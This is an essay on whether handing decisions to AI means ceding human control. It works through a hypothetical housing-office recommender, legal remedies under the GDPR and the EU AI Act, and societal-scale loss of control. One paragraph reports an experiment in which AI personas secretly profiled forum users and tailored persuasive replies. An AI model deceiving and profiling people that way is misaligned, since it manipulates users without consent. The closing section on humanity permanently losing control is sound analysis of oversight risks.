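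Amodei replied to the Axios report the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its reporting. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern, the same words Altman had used. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had a mixed view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

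Others doubted that the denials settled much. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with what Amodei has said before, but he complains that the companies reject a handover but have no workable alternative if they build superintelligent systems.

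Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible but hard to apply. When a vendor's software rejects a family's housing application, it is completing a task, but it is also governing that family. A city that hands over 10,000 such decisions a year has handed over part of its government, even if the council still writes the rules. Consent is also harder to establish at this scale. Williams reports that a handover is extremely unpopular with the public, and if so, most of the people who would lose their say have not surrendered it willingly.

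### Four tests

The main test of whether people have delegated a decision or ceded it is whether they can still take it back in practice. To judge whether they gave it up willingly, it also helps to ask whether they knew what they were giving up, had a real alternative, and endorse the result later.

Whether people can take back control is the easiest thing to observe. A city can test this by switching off the recommender for two weeks without warning and counting how many applications its officers decide and how many they get wrong. The person who lost the decision must be able to take it back, so a button that lets an officer reject a recommendation doesn't help an applicant who can't get the officer to press it.

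Mill thought the state could require a warning label on poison because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Researchers can test whether people know who makes a decision, and for what purpose, by asking them. They can also inform only some people and compare how the two groups behave. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this with 60 British policy positions on which chatbots had previously been persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect, so some of its influence had depended on their not knowing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a little advance information helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. The housing office could tell half its applicants that no officer reads their files and see how many more of them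 ask for an officer to do so.

Whether people have a real alternative is partly a matter of judgement. If an officer takes nine months to decide and the software takes two weeks, the difference is measurable, but whether a family in temporary shelter can reasonably wait nine months is not. Some alternatives are also open to a group but not to any single member. The man who spoke to Teslo could not stop the industry by resigning, but governments might be able to stop it by acting together.

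Later endorsement is hard to interpret. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments in an online forum over four months. The personas inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from old posts and tailored their replies. Users and moderators objected to the deception and the profiling after the experiment ended. Their objections are good evidence that they did not endorse it. Approval would have been weaker evidence of endorsement, because people may approve of what they have got used to.

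An experiment could test for such adaptation by applying Elster's condition. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who let an AI assistant answer their messages and randomly assign 500 of them to write their own for two months, while the other 500 keep using the assistant. Both groups would then choose whether to use the assistant from then on. If 450 in each group choose it, adaptation probably doesn't explain their contentment. If 450 of those who kept using it choose it but only 200 of those who took the break do, adaptation probably explains a lot. The test works only on people who can still write their own messages, so researchers would have to run it before people lose that ability.

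## Whether a slow, shared loss can be turned into a claim

Tests like these can show that people have lost a working power to decide. A complaint also needs someone who could answer it and something that would put it right. "AI is taking over housing policy" has neither. A claim that a court or a council could examine has to name:

- whose say has fallen
- which decisions it covered
- the baseline
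- how far the say has fallen since then
- who is responsible
- what evidence would defeat the claim
- what the remedy should be

In the housing office, applicants might claim to have lost the chance to persuade an officer to go against the software's recommendation. In the first year, when officers judged 1,000 files with and without the applicant's explanation, the explanation changed 60 decisions. Now it changes two (both figures are invented). The city is responsible because it let officers approve files without reading them. The claim fails if the test is repeated and explanations again change about 60 decisions. The remedy is for officers to read the files again.

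Real claimants could not prove the baseline figure of 60, because few offices test how persuadable their officers are before buying software. A claimant could point to a similar office that never bought the software, but the city would reply that its own officers had always been stricter.

### The housing office under six views

| View | Whose say, over what | Baseline | Size of the fall | Who answers | What defeats the claim | Remedy |
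|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only further losses count | Families refused by mistake, over their own homes | The answer an officer would have given | The value of the home | The city, if careless | An officer would have refused too | Damages for the home |
| A lost choice is damage | People whose own choice it was | A choice properly offered | One choice | Whoever took it | The choice was never the claimant's | A fixed sum |
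| Data protection | Applicants whom software alone judged | The right to human review | What each applicant suffered | The city, perhaps the vendor | An officer had a real choice | Compensation, an explanation |
| The right to be heard | All 10,000 applicants, over their own files | The hearing the law requires | A hearing or none | The city | No law required a hearing | A declaration, a new hearing |
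| Freedom from domination | Applicants and the council | A power that someone can check | Time and cost of stopping a bad update | The city and the vendor | Someone independent can overrule the software | Outside review, a way to leave |
| Control has a price | Anyone who values a human decision | What people are entitled to keep | What they would accept to give it up | Nobody in particular | They would pay to let software decide | A payment |

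The view that only further losses count gives the clearest claim to the fewest people. Suppose 300 of the 480 mistakes are wrongful refusals, and an officer who read the files would have housed 40 of those families. A court could put a figure on what the 40 lost, and the other 9,960 applicants would have no claim. But the 40 would be hard to identify, because all 300 families got the same letter and only a fresh decision on each file would show which ones would have been housed.

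In *Daaka*, Justice Or treated a lost choice as damage. That approach doesn't help applicants, because they never had the power to grant their own applications. It would fit the case of someone whose AI assistant turned down invitations without asking her.

Data protection law offers a stronger basis for a claim. Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies because officers approve everything without reading it, and the city is an obvious defendant. But a national law may authorise the software, and each applicant has to show that she personally suffered some harm. The claim also fails if officers have a real choice, even if they seldom use it, so an office whose officers stick to their own view in 7 percent of the cases where they disagree with the software might avoid liability.

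The right to be heard covers everyone, and nobody has to prove that a hearing would have changed the result, but the right depends on a legal duty. If the city's rules require it only to check each form against fixed criteria, the city may never have owed anyone a chance to persuade an officer.

Republican theorists can object before anything has gone wrong by pointing to the vendor's power to change recommendations unnoticed. The city could answer by showing that an independent reviewer would catch a bad update within a week, but nobody can convert the result of that test into a sum of money. Economists, by contrast, can estimate how much applicants would accept in return for losing a human decision, but they can't tell from that estimate whether the city or the vendor should pay it.

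### Contributions too small to notice

Responsibility is the hardest element to establish under every view, because so many people contributed. The vendor can say it sold advice that officers were free to reject. Officers can say managers gave them too many files to read. Each councillor voted for a few modest changes. If 25 officers share the work equally, one who went back to reading all her files would restore a human decision to 4 percent of applicants. Approving one more file unread affects one family in 10,000.

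The philosopher Derek Parfit considered contributions like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Every torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the pain by too little for the victim to notice, but by the end the victim is in agony. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

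Parfit thought the torturers act as wrongly as they did before. One reason might be that pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer slightly harms a thousand people. His other reason, which doesn't depend on unnoticed pain, is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He also thought it mattered whether each member knew that enough others were doing the same.

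The officers differ from the torturers mainly in what they know. An officer who believes her colleagues still read their files may reasonably think her own shortcuts do no harm. If the city publishes a report showing that nobody rejected a recommendation all year, neither she nor the councillors can reasonably think that any longer, so more people are responsible than before.

An employer is generally liable for what its staff do at work, so an applicant can sue the city without working out which officer or manager was at fault. That rule doesn't help when a loss builds up across many organisations. Suppose a town's 1,000 private landlords adopt the same tenant-screening program one after another, and it wrongly gives a family a low score. After the first landlord adopts it, the family can still ask 999 others. After the 900th they can ask 100, and after the last they can ask none. Blaming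 only the last landlord would be unfair, because all the others did the same. But if a court awarded the family €3,000 and divided the bill equally, each landlord would owe €3.

The family would do better to sue the vendor, which contributed to every refusal. Suing would be harder if ten vendors had sold similar programs trained on similar data.

Courts in climate cases have accepted that a party can be liable for its part in a shared harm, even if that part is small. In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch government argued that Dutch emissions made little difference to the world's climate. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the state responsible for its own part and upheld an order to cut emissions. In 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer. He wanted the German energy company RWE to pay about half a percent of the cost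 of protecting his town from a glacial flood, roughly its share of past emissions. The court rejected his claim because the risk to his house was too low, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay its share.

Responsibility for a loss of control is harder to divide up than responsibility for emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but handing software a thousand criminal court decisions probably matters more than handing it a thousand parking fines.

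### Individual, collective and societal harm

Some losses may have no particular victim. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI. Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person, such as someone who is discriminated against by a biased facial recognition system. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group. Societal harm sets back an interest of society as a whole, such as living in a society that treats people equally. People share that interest even if the facial recognition system never scans them.

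One of her examples resembles the housing office case. Officials use AI to help decide who gets benefits, but they may not know enough to judge its output, and a backlog of cases makes careful review seem like just a delay. A family that wrongly loses its benefits suffers individual harm. Society is also harmed because officials no longer really answer for whether their decisions are lawful, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit.

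Smuha thinks this interest goes beyond the sum of individual interests. That is debatable, because it is hard to see how the rule of law could matter to society if it didn't matter to any citizen. But her practical argument holds either way, since a loss spread this thinly gives hardly anyone a reason to sue. People may not know about the loss (the knowledge gap problem), or they may find it too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). They may also have accepted it in return for some benefit to themselves (the egocentrism problem), as with a family that got its flat in two weeks and has little reason to ask whether anyone read its file.

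She borrows her solution from EU environmental law, which imposes duties before anyone has proved damage. Before authorities approve a project likely to affect the environment significantly, someone must assess its effects and the public must have a chance to comment. An EU agency publishes independent information about the state of the environment. People can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, and they can challenge decisions that break these rules without showing personal harm.

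Before buying the recommender, a city that followed her proposals would publish an assessment of its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Residents could comment, auditors would check the system once it was running, and anyone could go to court if the city skipped the assessment. A resident would only have to prove that the city had published no assessment, which is much easier than proving that the 9,520 people with correct decisions had lost something.

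But the claim would then be about the assessment rather than the loss. A city could publish an excellent assessment, predict that its officers would stop reading files, and buy the software anyway, just as a government can build a motorway after an environmental report predicts serious damage. Smuha also accepts that an interest like the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, though she thinks monitors could break it down into more concrete parts. One such part could be how often officers prevail when they disagree with the software.

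National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* identifies a similar gap in EU law. It argues that the rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and so miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful.

### €1 million or €30 million

Suppose the housing office is in an EU country and a court decides to compensate all 10,000 applicants. The city would owe €1 million at the €100 per person that Germany's Federal Court suggested for leaked Facebook data, or €30 million at the €3,000 that the woman in Bayreuth received over her credit scores. Neither case is a good match, because nobody leaked the applicants' data and most of them have not been repeatedly refused without knowing why.

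A city can hardly budget for a liability that might be 30 times larger than it expects. But the exact sum matters less if the aim is to change what the city does. If having officers read every file would cost €300,000 a year, paying every applicant €100 would already cost more.

Smuha's threshold problem weakens this incentive, because few people will go to court for €100. If 5 percent of applicants sue, the city pays €50,000 at the lower figure and €1.5 million at the higher one. Each award would have to reach €600 before ignoring the files cost the city as much as reading them. A consumer group could sue on everyone's behalf, but if each applicant had to prove damage separately, it would meet the same obstacle as Lloyd did against Google.

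### Remedies other than money

A court can declare that the city acted unlawfully without putting a monetary value on the loss, and a declaration costs almost nothing. The prisoners in *Osborn* received one, and the Parole Board held many more oral hearings in the years that followed. But a declaration helps only if the losing side changes what it does, and a city could respond with a token review in which officers open each file for ten seconds.

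An order to restore human review would give future applicants a chance to persuade someone. A court can't see whether an officer is thinking about a file, so the order would have to include a test, such as blind decisions on a sample of files each year. The court should not set a target for how often officers prevail, because officers could meet it by insisting on trivial disagreements.

Restoring review may also make decisions worse. Going back to the first year's error rate would mean 20 extra mistakes a year, and anyone asking for this remedy has to defend that. A narrower order could require a human decision only for refused applicants who ask for one, so that officers spend their time on the people most likely to want it.

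A duty to keep the handover reversible would require the city to be able to take the decisions back from the software within, say, three months, and to prove it with a yearly drill. It would not change the software's answers or help an applicant whom no officer has heard. It is better suited to a loss that everyone shares, because nobody has to prove a loss of their own.

Basing the claim on a duty also avoids most of the argument about responsibility. If the council has a duty to keep 15 officers in practice and only four can pass the drill, it has broken that duty, whether the vendor, the managers or an earlier council caused the decline.

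### Human oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties of this kind on systems it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that these include systems public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public assistance, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the European Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so a city can't avoid the classification by having an officer sign every decision. Applicants therefore get more protection here than under Article 22 of the GDPR.

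Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject that output in any particular case, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

A housing office could satisfy most of Article 14 of the AI Act and still have officers who never reject anything. They have a reject button, and the manual could include a paragraph on automation bias. Article 14 covers what officers are able to do, and it mainly binds the vendor. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. An officer can understand automation bias and still defer to the system because she has 60 files to finish by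 Friday. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign its oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, which would be a better basis for a complaint against the city.

Article 14 also treats oversight as a way to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A sceptic could therefore fully support it without believing that anyone loses anything when an officer stops making the decisions.

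The article was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems like the recommender, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The housing office would decide about 26,700 applications in the 32 months from December 2027 to August 2030. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so another city could buy the unchanged recommender in 2028 and be covered too.

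Article 86 gives applicants themselves the right to ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the system's role in it and the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers people whom the decision significantly affects in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A family that the office turned away could use this right, but one that got a home probably could not.

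An honest explanation might show that the software recommended a refusal and the officer never opened the file. Article 86 would not entitle the family to a new decision, but they would have evidence that most applicants lack. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that people use such an explanation to support a complaint to the authorities. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines the right could become a formality.

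It is less clear when the right begins. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act applying generally from August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is also worded to cover the whole Act. A city that installed its recommender early could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030. Applicants might still have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, and Article 86 does not apply where they do.

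National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them without showing a personal loss, which addresses one of Smuha's criticisms of the Commission's 2021 draft. But each country decides how far the authorities can fine public bodies, and the Act gives applicants no compensation, so they have to seek it under the GDPR or national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI.

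In June 2026, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine member states had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires, 12 had partly done so and six had named none. All 27 had chosen bodies to protect fundamental rights. Under the 2026 regulation, those bodies must go through the market surveillance authority to get documents about a system under the Act, so they could not do this in the six countries that had named no authority. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

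### Central banks, drug regulators and satellite navigation

People often hand over decisions with good results, so a claim is too broad if it implies that every such handover is wrong. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer had set until then. Voters lost almost all of the indirect say they had through the Chancellor, and it is easy to identify the decisions, the baseline and the party responsible.

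The claim still fails, because the voters' representatives can take the decision back. Parliament can repeal the law that made the Bank independent, the government sets the inflation target, and ministers can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances. None of these powers depends on whether the Bank sets rates well.

The European Central Bank is a harder case. Its independence rests on treaties that every member state would have to agree to change, so voters in any one country have no realistic way to end it. German voters who complained about its bond purchases had a point about this lack of control. Defenders can answer that governments made the bank hard to control on purpose, so that politicians could not cut interest rates before an election, and that national parliaments openly approved this. The housing council, by contrast, never decided to make its handover hard to reverse.

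People can lose the ability to judge how well someone else makes a decision without ceding it, as long as independent experts can still judge it. A medicines agency decides which drugs patients can buy, and few members of parliament could tell whether it had read a clinical trial correctly. But university researchers, drug companies and foreign regulators can all read the same trial and object, and courts can require the agency to give reasons. A city could depend on software in the same way if outside experts could examine it, but not if the only people able to judge the recommender worked for the vendor.

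Satellite navigation takes little control from drivers, who pick the destination and can ignore any instruction, but control was a concern for governments. The United States runs GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments then built their own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on a signal controlled by another country's military, and they didn't need to show that this dependence had caused material harm.

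The same test would count against some arrangements that involve no AI, which seems right. If a council outsourced its benefits office ten years ago and no longer has anyone who understands the rules, it is in much the same position as one that relies on a recommender.

### What no claimant could bring

Suppose each of a country's 1,000 cities uses a recommender and has a plan for doing without it. Every plan relies on hiring 15 experienced officers, and only 300 are available nationwide. An inspector who visits any one city would find its plan sound. But only 20 cities could carry out their plans at the same time, and a fault in a shared product could affect all 1,000 on the same day. No city has broken its duty to keep the handover reversible, and no applicant could prove that her own city did anything wrong.

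A national regulator could find this out by adding up the plans, so part of the worry about a whole society losing control can be measured even though nobody could sue over it.

Other parts are harder to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that humanity could permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and any realistic way of restoring it, while people stay alive and prosperous. The paper does not treat delegation alone as enough to cause this, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each stage of the loss it describes needs its own evidence: people first transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful agency, and finally lose the means of getting it back.

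A claim that humanity is losing control of its direction has a doubtful baseline, because humanity as a whole has never chosen its direction. People never collectively decided to have the Industrial Revolution, for example. But they have had some ability to correct particular mistakes. Governments banned leaded petrol and agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, though both took years. The claim would be more convincing if it were about losing that ability, because researchers could at least compare how long societies take to fix a problem after discovering it.

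A price would not measure the loss either. Most of the people affected may not have been born yet, so nobody can ask what they would accept. They might also grow up content with an arrangement their grandparents would have refused. Courts might be little help if judges came to rely on AI as heavily as the housing officers do.

Permanence is the hardest claim to prove, because someone would have to show that every future attempt to reverse the loss would fail. By the time the evidence was conclusive, no remedy would work. Anyone who wants to act sooner has to argue from risk, and legislators can act on a risk without a claimant, as they do when they make banks hold capital against losses that may never happen.
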